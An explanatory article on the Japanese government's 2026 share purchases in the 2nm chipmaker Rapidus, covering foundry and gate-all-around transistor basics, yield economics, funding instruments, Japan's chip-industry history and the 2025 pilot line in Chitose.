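# Japan's 250 billion yen investment in the chipmaker Rapidus

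## What the government bought, and the terms needed to follow the story

In 2026 the Japanese government bought 250 billion yen (about $1.6 billion) of shares in Rapidus, 100 billion yen in February and 150 billion yen in June, and became its largest shareholder. Eight Japanese firms founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2nm chips, the most advanced generation now in volume production, on the northern island of Hokkaido. The money is for equipment to mass-produce 2nm chips and for research on the next generation, 1.4nm, according to Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). As of December 2026, Rapidus is still developing its process on a pilot line, a production line for testing before mass production. It plans to start making standard 2nm chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028. It has just delayed its high-performance chips for AI data centres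 until April 2028 or later, according to Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*.

### Foundries and the 2nm generation

Rapidus is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies that design them. The designer works out the circuits, sends the foundry a finished layout and sells the chip under its own name. For example, AMD designs a server processor called Venice, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it on a 2nm process. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) included the start of Venice's volume production in the market news in its slides for a June meeting of its panel on next-generation chips, *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026).

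A "fabless" chip designer has no factories of its own, so it avoids the cost of building them. The foundry bears that cost whether or not anybody orders. This is why Rapidus needs stable orders to keep its plant busy, as DIGITIMES pointed out, and why a foundry can master its technology and still go out of business.

"2nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation. A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and decades ago the number in such a name roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, but it no longer does. A 2021 roadmap from the engineering society IEEE projected that neighbouring gates in this generation would sit 45 nm apart and the most closely packed wires 20 nm apart, measured from centre to centre.

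TSMC's plans suggest that process names are not actual lengths. In April 2026 the company announced A13, a shrunken version of its coming A14 process. The names stand for 13 and 14 ångströms, or 1.3 and 1.4 nm. If those were real lengths, moving a chip from A14 to A13 would cut its area by about 14 percent, because (13/14)² is about 0.86. METI puts the actual saving at about 6 percent.

A smaller number in the name means a newer process that packs in more transistors, or runs them faster or on less power, than the same company's previous one. Two companies' 2nm processes can differ considerably in density and speed, so a 2nm chip from Rapidus may not match one from TSMC. The Government of Japan (2024) wrote that factories abroad were mass-producing 3nm chips while the most advanced chip made in Japan was 40nm.

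TSMC also changed the shape of its transistors when it moved from 3nm to 2nm, and Rapidus has to build the new shape without having mass-produced the old one. A transistor is a switch. Current runs through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on an electrode beside it, called the gate, turns the current on or off. In the fin design, which became standard during the 2010s, the channel is a fin that stands up from the surface, and the gate covers three of its sides, leaving the bottom open to the silicon underneath. The shorter the channel gets, the more current leaks past the gate when the switch is supposed to be off.

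In a gate-all-around (GAA) transistor, the channel is a small stack of horizontal sheets, each completely surrounded by gate material. The transistor shuts off better than one whose gate leaves a side open, so the chip wastes less power or can run at a lower voltage. It is also much harder to build. The manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches the silicon-germanium out from between the sheets, and then fills the gaps, which are only about ten nanometres high, with several different materials. If the filling is uneven, the transistor switches at the wrong voltage.

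Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on chips. Chips are made on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. The manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the pattern of one layer onto it, develops the film like a photograph, and etches the silicon or metal left bare. It repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. Light cannot easily print details much finer than its wavelength. The previous kind of machine uses ultraviolet light of 193 nm, so it needs several exposures to build up the finest patterns, and each exposure must line up with the last. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can often print the same pattern in one exposure. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors.

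James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, reported in July that Rapidus had EUV running and a GAA prototype, but that no customer had committed to buying in volume.

### Memory cells, design kits and yield

Once a chipmaker has made transistors that switch, it still has much to do before it has a working processor, and the first obstacle is usually memory. Processors keep the data they need immediately in SRAM (static random-access memory), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits. One SRAM cell stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, and usually takes six transistors. Four form two circuits that each reverse their input, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each circuit feeds the other, so the pair settles into one of two stable states and holds it while the power is on. The other two transistors connect the pair to the wires used to read and write the bit.

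The circuit is simple, but an advanced logic chip needs hundreds of millions of copies of it, as *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) noted in November on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Designers also pack these cells as tightly as the process allows, and the transistors in each cell must match closely, or the stored bit may flip when the processor reads it.

If one memory cell in a billion fails at random, about 74 percent of chips with 300 million cells have no bad cells. If one in a hundred million fails, the share drops to about 5 percent. Designers add spare cells to replace bad ones, which helps when there are few failures. So a foundry that can show good transistors has not yet shown much about its memory. Rapidus ran into trouble with memory in 2026. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described going from functioning GAA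 transistors to working memory cells as considerably harder for the company than making the transistors.

Customers cannot start a serious design until they know how the foundry's transistors and memory cells behave. They learn this from the process design kit, or PDK, a set of files and rules from the foundry. It includes mathematical models of how each type of transistor responds to voltage and temperature, rules on how close together two wires may run, and files that software uses to check a layout against those rules. The models' accuracy depends on how settled the manufacturing process is. If the foundry changes how it builds the transistors, it has to measure them again and reissue the kit, and customers may have to redo part of their work.

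A design drawn for one foundry's kit can't be moved to another foundry without a lot of expensive rework. Customers therefore commit to a foundry well before they see a finished chip, and a late kit delays their orders. Rapidus planned to issue two kits by March 2027, a standard one for products such as cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centres, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which relayed a report in the Japanese business daily Nikkei. The high-performance kit is now behind schedule.

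Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and it largely determines whether a foundry makes money. Processing a wafer costs the same however many of its chips work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wafer costs 4 million yen to process and holds 200 chips. At a yield of 80 percent, the foundry gets 160 working chips, and each costs 25,000 yen. At 40 percent, it gets 80, and each costs 50,000 yen. If a rival sells an equivalent chip for 35,000 yen, a foundry with a 40 percent yield loses 15,000 yen on each chip it sells at that price.

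Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the yield, or share of chips without a defect, is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 82 percent for a chip of one square centimetre and about 30 percent for a chip of six square centimetres. Processors for AI data centres tend to be very large, which makes them a difficult first product. New processes nearly always start with poor yields and improve as engineers find the causes, and 环球网 reported that Rapidus would probably need time to raise its yield after production begins.

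### Research money, guarantees and shares

Most of the state's money has reached Rapidus as research funding. The government commissions the development work this pays for and receives no shares in return. METI puts this funding at about 1.7 trillion yen up to March 2026, with another 631.5 billion yen approved for the following year. Together, these sums are more than nine times the 250 billion yen the government paid for its shares.

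The government's plan also includes loan guarantees. Under a guarantee, a bank lends the money and the state promises to repay the bank, but pays only if the borrower can't. METI wants Rapidus to borrow more than 2 trillion yen from private lenders with the help of such guarantees.

Buying shares makes the state a part-owner of Rapidus, which keeps the money permanently and owes no interest on it. If Rapidus failed, the research money would already be spent, though the state would keep whatever it owns at the site. The state would also have to cover whatever the bank could not recover on a guaranteed loan. Its shares would entitle it only to what was left after lenders and other creditors had been paid, which in a failed chip factory may well be nothing. If Rapidus prospered, the research contracts and guarantees would bring the state little direct income beyond taxes and perhaps a fee, but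 its shares would rise in value and it could sell them.

One category can also become another. The government owns assets at the Rapidus production site and is considering giving them to the company in exchange for more shares, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus*.

Shares normally give their owners votes on matters such as who sits on the board, but a company can also issue shares that carry ownership without a vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The state holds 60, but only 10 of them carry votes. Private investors hold the other 40, which all carry votes. The state owns 60 percent of the company but has only 10 of the 50 votes, or 20 percent. If its other 50 shares became voting shares, it would have 60 of 100 votes and could win any vote decided by a simple majority.

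The February purchase gave the government 11.5 percent of the votes in Rapidus, as the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, explained in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Most of the government's shares are non-voting, but it can convert them into voting shares in a defined emergency, which would raise its share of the votes to as much as 60 percent. It also holds a golden share, a single share whose holder can veto certain listed decisions of the company, as Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* reported. The golden share does not let the government impose decisions.

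### The three public bodies and the Japanese fiscal year

"The government" here mostly means METI, which runs chip policy, decides how much support to propose for Rapidus and submits the necessary budget to parliament each year. The shares belong to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI whose original job was to spread the use of computing in Japan. IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency and kept the initials, so documents from 2026 use both names for the same shareholder.

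The research money comes separately, through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research agency also under METI. NEDO commissions the development work from Rapidus and reviews the results. A technical setback therefore first affects NEDO's reviews and the next year's research budget, while IPA, as a shareholder, has already invested its money.

Japanese budgets and company plans use fiscal years that start in April and are named for the calendar year in which they start. Both share purchases took place in calendar 2026, but one falls in fiscal 2025 and the other in fiscal 2026.

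| Fiscal year | Calendar dates | Events and plans at Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 | State buys 100 billion yen of shares (February) |
| 2026 | April 2026 to March 2027 | State buys 150 billion yen of shares (June) |
| 2027 | April 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of standard 2nm chips, in the second half |
| 2028 | April 2028 to March 2029 | Earliest start of high-performance AI chips |
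| 2031 | April 2031 to March 2032 | Planned stock market listing |

The mismatch between fiscal and calendar years makes press reports look more contradictory than they are. A start "in the second half of fiscal 2027" can fall as late as March 2028. That probably explains why 东方财富网 gave 2028 as the original target for mass production and 2032 for the listing, while METI's timetable has fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2031.

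## 2022 to 2024: why Japan founded Rapidus and paid for its research

According to METI's *半導体戦略（概略）* (2021), the outline of its chip strategy, Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 percent in 1988 to 10.0 percent in 2019. Over the same period, American companies' share rose from 36.8 to 50.7 percent, and the share of companies elsewhere in Asia rose from 3.3 to 25.2 percent. METI also asked in the outline whether Japan's share might one day fall to almost nothing. Hutcheson, in *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, puts Japan's peak share lower, at 46 percent.

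The two figures partly overstate the collapse, because the 1988 share rested largely on DRAM, the working memory in computers, and Japan stayed strong in other chips after losing that market. The electronics industry association JEITA called the fall from 50 to 10 percent a superficial reading in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2021), because Japanese firms still ranked near the top in image sensors, flash memory and controllers for cars. Sony alone had 54 percent of the image sensor market in 2019. Japan's real gap was in advanced logic chips, which perform computations.

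### How Japan lost its lead

METI blamed five things for the decline of Japan's chip industry. A trade agreement with the United States restricted Japanese chipmakers just as they dominated memory, and in the 1990s they missed the industry's shift from memory to logic. The industry then split into fabless designers and foundries, but Japan's chip divisions stayed inside big electronics groups that struggled to separate and merge them. Those groups' own products were becoming less competitive, and Japan was slow to invest in digital services, so fewer customers at home needed advanced chips. After the bubble economy burst, Japanese firms also cut investment, while South Korea, Taiwan and China subsidised their own firms for years.

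The last cause METI gave was partly self-criticism. From the late 1990s Japan spent heavily on chip research, but it tried to do everything itself and built no ties to the international research hubs at imec in Belgium and Albany in New York State, both of which Rapidus later went to.

Academic accounts mostly agree, but their emphasis differs. 谷光太郎, in *90年代日本半導体産業後退原因の一考察*, stresses that American firms specialised after losing to Japanese competitors in DRAM: Intel in processors, Texas Instruments in signal processors, and Micron in memory. 中馬宏之 (Hiroyuki Chuma), in *半導体産業における日本勢の盛衰要因を探る*, adds the quickening pace of the DRAM market and the growing complexity of manufacturing. 中屋雅夫 (Masao Nakaya), in *日本半導体産業の課題* (2012), reports that Japanese chip companies grew by about 4 percent a year in the 2000s, roughly half the world rate. American firms kept pace with the world market, so the share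 Japan lost in that decade went to its Asian neighbours. METI was arguing for subsidies when it listed those of Japan's rivals among the causes, and specialisation deserves more weight than METI gave it.

Japan's lack of a leading-edge logic factory follows fairly directly from this history. When Japan led the world, its electronics companies designed and made chips for their own products, but they later began buying them from other companies, as METI recounted in *経済産業省における半導体政策の動向について* (2026). Each new generation of factory cost more, and there were fewer and fewer chips to make in it. By 2021 the most advanced logic plants in Japan made 40nm chips. One belonged to Renesas, which sent its more advanced designs to TSMC, and another to the Taiwanese foundry UMC, which had bought it from Fujitsu. Japan had more chip factories than any other country, but many were old. METI estimated that one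 new advanced factory would cost 500 billion to 1 trillion yen.

The government had a security reason to invest, because Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for more than 70 percent of advanced chip manufacturing and a war or blockade could cut Japan off from that supply. METI also feared that new subsidised factories in the United States might draw Japanese suppliers abroad. Japan was still strong in this part of the industry, selling about 90 percent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and about 70 percent of the film itself. *Japan sees peril in U.S. chip hub to counter China* (Kelly, 2021) reported that officials worried the American plans could finish off what remained of Japanese chipmaking.

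METI's remedy in 2021 was to attract a foreign foundry. In June 2022 it approved up to 476 billion yen for a TSMC joint venture in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, that makes logic chips of the 12nm to 28nm generations. The plant helps carmakers, but leading-edge production remains in Taiwan. When a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party backed the foreign-foundry plan in May 2021, it added that Japan should not rule out rebuilding production by its own efforts. Rapidus is such an effort, though it uses a great deal of foreign technology.

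### Elpida and the case that this time is different

Critics of Rapidus often cite Elpida, Japan's last DRAM maker. NEC and Hitachi formed it in 1999 by merging their memory businesses, and Mitsubishi's memory business joined later, so by late 2002 Japan had one DRAM maker, down from six. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought 30 billion yen of Elpida's preferred shares. Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, and Micron took it over in 2013.

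Elpida failed, but its Hiroshima factory still makes DRAM under Micron. Since 2022, METI has approved up to about 713 billion yen of subsidies for production there, more than twenty times what the Development Bank invested in Elpida's shares. A state investment can therefore fail while the plant and the jobs survive under a foreign owner, with further public money.

Compared with Elpida, an earlier precedent, Rapidus looks less risky in one respect and more risky in another. Elpida sold memory chips, a commodity priced on the world market, and falling prices hurt it badly. Rapidus is less exposed to such falls because a foundry makes chips to order. But Elpida had working factories, products and customers when the state invested in it, and Rapidus had none of these when it was founded.

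The government responds to such comparisons by saying it has learned from the years when Japan worked alone. It chose foreign partners from the start and committed far more money, sooner. JEITA agrees in its *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), recalling that people used to mock chip policy as slow, small and unrealistic. JEITA's members benefit from the new policy, so their approval is weak evidence. In *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2025年版* (2025), the association had acknowledged that the strategy met much criticism at first.

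The plan addresses only some of the causes on METI's own list. Foreign partners reduce isolation, public money addresses underinvestment, and a foundry fits the way the industry now divides its work, but none of this creates customers. METI's *Outline of Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* (2024) lists finding uses for next-generation chips first among the challenges. The same slides show that the state-sponsored research centre working alongside Rapidus still had a vacancy in the post for creating such uses, almost two years after Rapidus began.

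### Eight shareholders and 7.3 billion yen

In May 2022, Japan and the United States agreed on principles for chip cooperation and announced a joint task force on next-generation chips. In June, the Japanese government set a goal of having a domestic base for designing and making these chips in the second half of the 2020s. Rapidus was founded in August. On 11 November, METI awarded it a research project worth up to 70 billion yen after an open call and a review by a selection committee, according to METI's *Announcement Regarding Efforts Toward the Establishment of Design and Manufacturing Bases* (2022).

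Rapidus's chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, had been president of Tokyo Electron, a large maker of chip equipment. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, had run the Japanese business of the American storage company Western Digital. Higashi also became chairman of the new research centre, the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), which brings together universities and national laboratories to develop technology for Rapidus and its successors.

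Rapidus's eight corporate shareholders were Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso, Sony, the telecoms groups NTT and SoftBank, the electronics company NEC, the flash-memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. Together they invested 7.3 billion yen, according to Asia News Network's *New Japanese firm aims to start producing next-generation semiconductors by 2027* (2022). The bank invested 300 million yen and the others 1 billion yen each (about $7 million at the time), a small sum for a company of Toyota's size. Several of the eight use advanced chips and could become customers, but their stakes gave them little extra reason to order from Rapidus.

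### Borrowing a process from IBM, and EUV skills from imec

A new foundry needs a manufacturing process, the hundreds of steps, materials and machine settings that turn a blank wafer into chips. TSMC and its rivals develop theirs over decades, building each generation on the last, but Rapidus had no previous generation to build on. In November 2022, METI's *Basic Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* named nine employees among Rapidus's principal staff, and two of the nine also held other jobs.

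IBM had a process for making 2nm chips but no factory to mass-produce them. It had transferred its chip plants to the foundry GlobalFoundries in 2015 but kept its research team in Albany, which made a 2nm test chip in 2021. Based on this laboratory work, IBM projected that the technology would perform 45 percent better than leading 7nm chips, which are three generations older, or use energy 75 percent more efficiently. The test chip did not establish what the yield would be in mass production.

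On 13 December 2022 IBM and Rapidus (2022) announced that they would develop IBM's process together for use in Japan. The agreement lets Rapidus commercialise the process, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM partners with new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus on advanced chip production* (2022). In their announcement, the companies did not state a price or royalty, or say whether IBM could license the process to others. By April 2024 about 100 Rapidus engineers were working with IBM's engineers in Albany. Much of the knowledge needed to make a process work is never written down, so they were there to learn it by running the process and then transfer it to Japan.

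A week earlier Rapidus had signed a memorandum of cooperation with imec, which develops manufacturing techniques with most of the world's big chipmakers. Rapidus needed help with EUV lithography. Japan's 40nm logic plants used older ultraviolet machines, so their engineers had no experience of printing a logic chip with EUV light. Under the terms in METI's *Minister Nishimura Attends the Signing Ceremony of the MOC* (2022), Rapidus would become a core partner in imec's research programme, run joint EUV projects and send engineers for training. The terms were loosely worded, using "intend" and "may", and imec was "willing to consider" a research team in Japan. Rapidus did join the core programme the following fiscal year.

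Sceptics thought the jump from 40nm to 2nm too large even with this help. Clarke wrote in *Japan's Rapidus signs up IMEC to support 2nm push* that the goal would be difficult to achieve. Reuters put the question to Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, in *IBM partners with new Japanese chip maker, Rapidus, to make advanced chips*. He replied, "It's not like you're starting from scratch", and pointed to Japan's strength in chip materials and equipment. His point is fair about Japan's suppliers but weaker about Rapidus, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel buy from the same suppliers and have the manufacturing experience as well.

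### Why Chitose

On 28 February 2023 Rapidus chose an industrial park in Chitose, a city on Hokkaido about 40 kilometres from Sapporo. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Koike cited the area's ample water and renewable energy. Chip factories rinse wafers with very pure water after many production steps, and Chitose has plentiful groundwater. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Semiconductor Alliance 'Rapidus' Considers Building Factory in Hokkaido*, New Chitose Airport is a ten-minute drive away, and Denso and the wafer maker SUMCO already had plants nearby. Asia Times also mentioned cheap land and a seaport.

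Hokkaido's drawback was that it had little chip industry. eeNews Europe's *Rapidus selects Hokkaido for 2nm wafer fab site* noted that observers raised this when Rapidus announced the site. A factory in an established cluster can hire experienced technicians from its neighbours and get a broken machine repaired quickly, whereas Rapidus would have to bring many of these people north. Koike conceded at the announcement that building a plant of this size in Hokkaido was a significant challenge, according to Construct Hokkaido's *Rapidus Building a State-of-the-Art Semiconductor Plant in Chitose City*. The government responded largely by training people locally. By June 2023, a Hokkaido council of companies, universities and officials, one of six such regional bodies in Japan, was working on this.

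### Who paid

Rapidus expected to spend about 5 trillion yen ($37 billion at the time), including research, to reach mass production. The founding shareholders' money would cover about 0.15 percent of that.

The state filled the gap through METI, which each year approved a work plan and a ceiling on the research funding for it. The ceilings below come from METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, a 2026 notice of further support for the company.

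| Fiscal year | Making chips (billion yen) | Packaging (billion yen) | Total ceiling (billion yen) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | none | 70 | Choosing the site, agreements with IBM and imec, ordering EUV equipment |
| 2023 | 260 | none | 260 | Foundations of the pilot line, sending researchers to Albany |
| 2024 | 536.5 | 53.5 | 590 | Installing machines, starting packaging research |
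| 2025 | 675.5 | 127 | 802.5 | Starting the pilot line, an early design kit |
| Total | 1,542 | 180.5 | 1,722.5 | |

Packaging means mounting finished chips in one unit and wiring them together, which matters for AI processors because they combine several chips. Rapidus entered this second programme in the spring of 2024, with IBM and research institutes in Germany and Singapore as partners. Part of the money for making chips went into systems for moving and tracking wafers faster, because Rapidus hopes to win customers by delivering sooner than larger foundries.

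With this money, Rapidus turned an empty site in early 2023 into a pilot line with working transistors by July 2025. But the state carried nearly all of the risk. Over the four years, it approved up to about 236 yen in support for every yen from the founding companies. For TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, by contrast, the government offered roughly 40 percent of the investment, and TSMC and its partners had to provide the rest. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, and its partners Sony and Denso wanted to buy them.

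The imbalance was foreseeable in 2022. An unnamed official told Reuters that the government would probably put in billions of dollars more, according to eeNews Europe's *Consortium forms Rapidus to get Japan back into chip race at 2nm*. At the press conference on 11 November, a reporter asked the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, how Japan would meet the project's need for capital and skilled people. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022), he replied by discussing the importance of chips for security and decarbonisation, training schemes at universities and technical colleges, and a 1.3 trillion yen supplementary budget for the whole chip industry. He gave no total for Rapidus and did not say when private investors would have to take over.

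## 2025: the pilot line and the first 2nm transistors

On 1 April 2025, Rapidus started a pilot line at its Chitose factory, IIM-1 (Innovative Integration for Manufacturing). On 10 July it measured its first working gate-all-around (GAA) transistors, made on the site, and in December it released an early design kit. These steps, all completed on time, show that Rapidus can build and run an advanced line quickly, but they don't show that it can make a processor at a price customers would pay.

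### Starting the line

Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and finished the clean room in 2024. Its EUV machine arrived in December 2024, and engineers made their first exposure with it on 1 April 2025, according to a company announcement republished by Design & Reuse. No other company had installed such advanced EUV equipment in Japan. The machine cost more than $300 million, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Design & Reuse also republished. By June the company had connected more than 200 machines.

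A first exposure shows that the machine can print one of the dozens of patterns a chip needs. Newer chip generations use EUV light for many more of these patterns. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by the senior Rapidus executive Ishimaru (2024), showed a 6.5-fold increase between 7nm and 3nm.

On 16 June 2025, engineers fed the first lot, or group of wafers, into the line. Processing took 12 days and 18 hours, and testing began on 28 June, according to an August talk by Rapidus's president (Koike (2025), in *Up and Running with Rapidus*).

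### How to build a gate-all-around transistor

The process Rapidus licensed from IBM uses stacked sheets of silicon as channels. Mukesh and Zhang (2022), in *A Review of the Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET Process Opportunities*, set out the usual order of work:

1. Grow alternating layers of silicon-germanium and silicon on the wafer. The silicon layers will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium only holds them apart for now.
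2. Etch the stack into narrow strips and fill the trenches between them with insulator.
3. Lay a temporary gate across each strip to mark where the real gate will go.
4. Etch the ends of the silicon-germanium layers back sideways and fill the small cavities with insulator. These plugs are the inner spacers.
5. Grow the source and drain, where current enters and leaves the transistor, onto the exposed ends of the silicon sheets.
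6. Remove the temporary gate and etch out the rest of the silicon-germanium. The silicon sheets now hang between the source and drain like planks between two walls.
7. Coat each sheet with a very thin insulator and fill the remaining space with the metals of the real gate.

The first step is easier to control than its equivalent in the older fin design. A manufacturer etches a fin to its width, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm, but grows a sheet to its thickness, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 nm. Lammers reported these figures from Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys.

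The inner spacers, which keep the gate from touching the source and drain, are the hardest part, according to imec's *Entering nanosheet transistor era*. The depth of the sideways etch that makes room for them sets the length of the gate. If the etch is too deep, the gate is too short and the transistor performs worse. If it is too shallow, the spacer is thin, and the chemicals used in step 6 can break through it and attack the source and drain.

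The depth of the cavities is also hard to check, because they lie inside the stack and the etch changes its volume by only about 1 percent. In *Development of SiGe Indentation Process Control for Gate-All-Around FET Technology Enablement*, Schmidt, Cepler and colleagues (2022) tested ways to measure it at IBM's Albany laboratory, where Rapidus later sent its engineers. They etched six wafers to five depths between 4 and 10.5 nm, then estimated the depths from reflected light. Factories need this kind of measurement because they can't cut open the wafers they want to sell. The estimates of average depth closely matched electron microscope images of wafers the team had cut open. When the team used an optical model to estimate the depth in each layer separately, the match was weakest for the bottom layer.

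Step 6 can fail in several ways. The etch has to remove silicon-germanium but leave silicon, which is a very similar material. Suppose it removes silicon-germanium 100 times faster than silicon. To clear the space under a sheet 70 nm wide, it must etch 35 nm inwards from each side. By then the sheet's edges have lost about 0.35 nm from each face, a noticeable loss on a sheet around 5 nm thick. Germanium may also remain in the gaps, and neighbouring sheets can stick together. Sun, Wang and colleagues found in *A Novel Si Nanosheet Channel Release Process* (2023) that stress from the source and drain can badly bend the sheets as they come free. To prevent this, they etched in several stages so that the stress eased gradually.

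To wrap the gate around the sheets, manufacturers use atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in extremely thin layers and reaches surfaces that face sideways or down. *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) describes how one pass coats all the stacked sheets. imec found that narrowing the gap between sheets from 13 to 7 nm improved switching performance by 10 percent, but a narrower gap makes it harder to fit in the insulator and metal. Chips also use two types of transistor that need different gate metals, so the manufacturer has to deposit a metal in the gaps of one type and keep it out of the other.

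IBM's version adds an insulating layer beneath the whole stack to stop current leaking through the silicon below. NY CREATES's *IBM Research debuts 2nm test chip with 50 billion transistors* listed this layer among the features that let IBM shorten the gate to 12 nm. In 2021, IBM expected foundries to start producing 2nm chips in late 2024, about three years before Rapidus plans to.

### What the July result shows

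Chiang and Wang report in *Rapidus showcases 2nm chip prototypes, eying 2027 mass production* that Koike presented a finished wafer to about 200 suppliers and prospective clients on 18 July. Press reports described prototype chips, but Rapidus itself claimed only that it had started prototyping GAA transistors and measuring their electrical characteristics.

This was still an achievement, because at least some transistors had survived all seven steps only 100 days after the line started, in a factory whose owner had never made a chip before. It also showed that a process from Albany could work on different machines in Hokkaido.

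Outsiders can learn little about the transistors' quality from these measurements. Koike's slides plot the current through a transistor against the voltage across it, with both in arbitrary units, which prevents comparison with TSMC's transistors. The curves also don't show how much transistors differ from one another, which matters in a processor with billions of them. A working circuit needs sound wiring as well, and a product needs transistors that keep working for years. By November 2026, Rapidus was reportedly struggling to turn its transistors into working memory cells.

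Rapidus did not publish a yield. Koike did not disclose how many functional chips the line had produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). The German technology site heise online wrote in *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* that the yield was probably still low, as is usual at this stage.

Rapidus initially aimed for a 50 percent yield, according to Chiang's *Rapidus targets swift 2nm chip delivery with initial 50% yield goal*. That goal is harder to reach for larger chips. If defects fall at random and half of all one-square-centimetre chips work, only about 1.6 percent of six-square-centimetre chips will. So a 50 percent yield on a small test chip would still leave Rapidus far from making large AI processors.

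METI listed better transistor performance and higher yield as Rapidus's two main tasks after July. The company was to run more trial wafers and keep dust and other sources of defects out of the clean room. METI said its expert panel had heard the details. The ministry left them out of the published plan to protect Rapidus's competitive position, so taxpayers have to rely largely on the panel's judgement.

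### One wafer at a time

Rapidus hopes to compete with larger foundries on speed. Ishimaru says an advanced wafer now takes nearly six months to make, and a chip takes about three years to go from idea to product. In his slides, Koike promises to cut wafer production from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders. These figures come from the company's own research, and the two executives give different current production times, since six months is about 180 days.

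Most of the promised gain comes from processing wafers one at a time. Chip factories already print and etch wafers individually, but they heat or coat many together in large furnaces. Rapidus wants to process each wafer individually at every step before packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

Suppose a furnace treats 100 wafers in five hours, and a single-wafer machine treats one in five minutes. A 25-wafer lot takes about two hours in the single-wafer machine. In the furnace it takes five hours, and it may first have to wait for three other lots to fill the furnace. But the furnace treats 20 wafers an hour and the single-wafer machine only 12, so Rapidus would need five single-wafer machines to match three furnaces, and would have to pay for the extra machines, floor space and maintenance.

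Single-wafer processing is most useful for experiments. All the wafers in a furnace get the same treatment, while a single-wafer machine can treat each one differently. Testing every combination of four temperatures, four gas pressures and four durations would require 64 tests, which would take 320 hours in the furnace and a little over five hours in the single-wafer machine. This helps a foundry a lot while it is still developing its process. Once the process has settled and customers want large volumes, the single-wafer machine's lower throughput matters more.

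Koike has promoted the idea since at least 2000, when he became head of Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture of Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC, and published a simulation of a factory that processed all wafers one at a time. According to Ishimaru, this cut production time by about 40 percent, or about 60 percent with lots of 13 wafers instead of 25. The promised cut from 120 days to 50, or 58 percent, is close to the simulation's better result. Yet the large chipmakers have kept their furnaces in the 25 years since, which suggests that for them the time saved has not been worth the lower throughput.

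Wafers also lose time waiting between machines. Most large factories carry them in boxes along overhead rails, where one carrier can hold up another. Rapidus has designed a grid that gives carriers more routes. Koike compared it to the robotic grids in automated warehouses. The first lot's time of under 13 days is weak evidence for the whole system, because a nearly empty factory has no queues. A busy factory can rush some lots only by making others wait. The first lot also beat the 15-day target for urgent orders, so its wafers probably carried few of the wiring layers that a finished chip needs.

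### How speed could raise the yield

Shorter production times let engineers learn faster. In each round, they make wafers, measure them, find a cause of defects and change the process. In a hypothetical example, measurement and analysis take 20 days, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining defects. If the process starts with one defect per square centimetre, about 37 percent of one-square-centimetre chips would work at first.

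| Days to make a wafer | Days per round | Full rounds in a year | Defects per cm² after a year | Yield of a 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 140 | 2 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 50 | 70 | 5 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 15 | 35 | 10 | 0.11 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the effect is why METI's plan relies on speed. METI expects Rapidus to use its faster trial runs to reach performance and yield good enough to win customers by the second half of fiscal 2027. Rapidus has time for about six 140-day rounds, or twelve 70-day rounds, between the first lot in June 2025 and October 2027.

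The example overstates Rapidus's advantage, because factories run many experiments side by side and engineers can test a single step without making a complete wafer. TSMC processes far more wafers, so it can learn more from each round even if its rounds take longer. Analysis time also limits the gain. In the table, wafer production time falls by 70 percent between the last two rows, but the number of rounds only doubles. Rapidus opened its own chip analysis centre in Chitose on 11 April 2026, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*.

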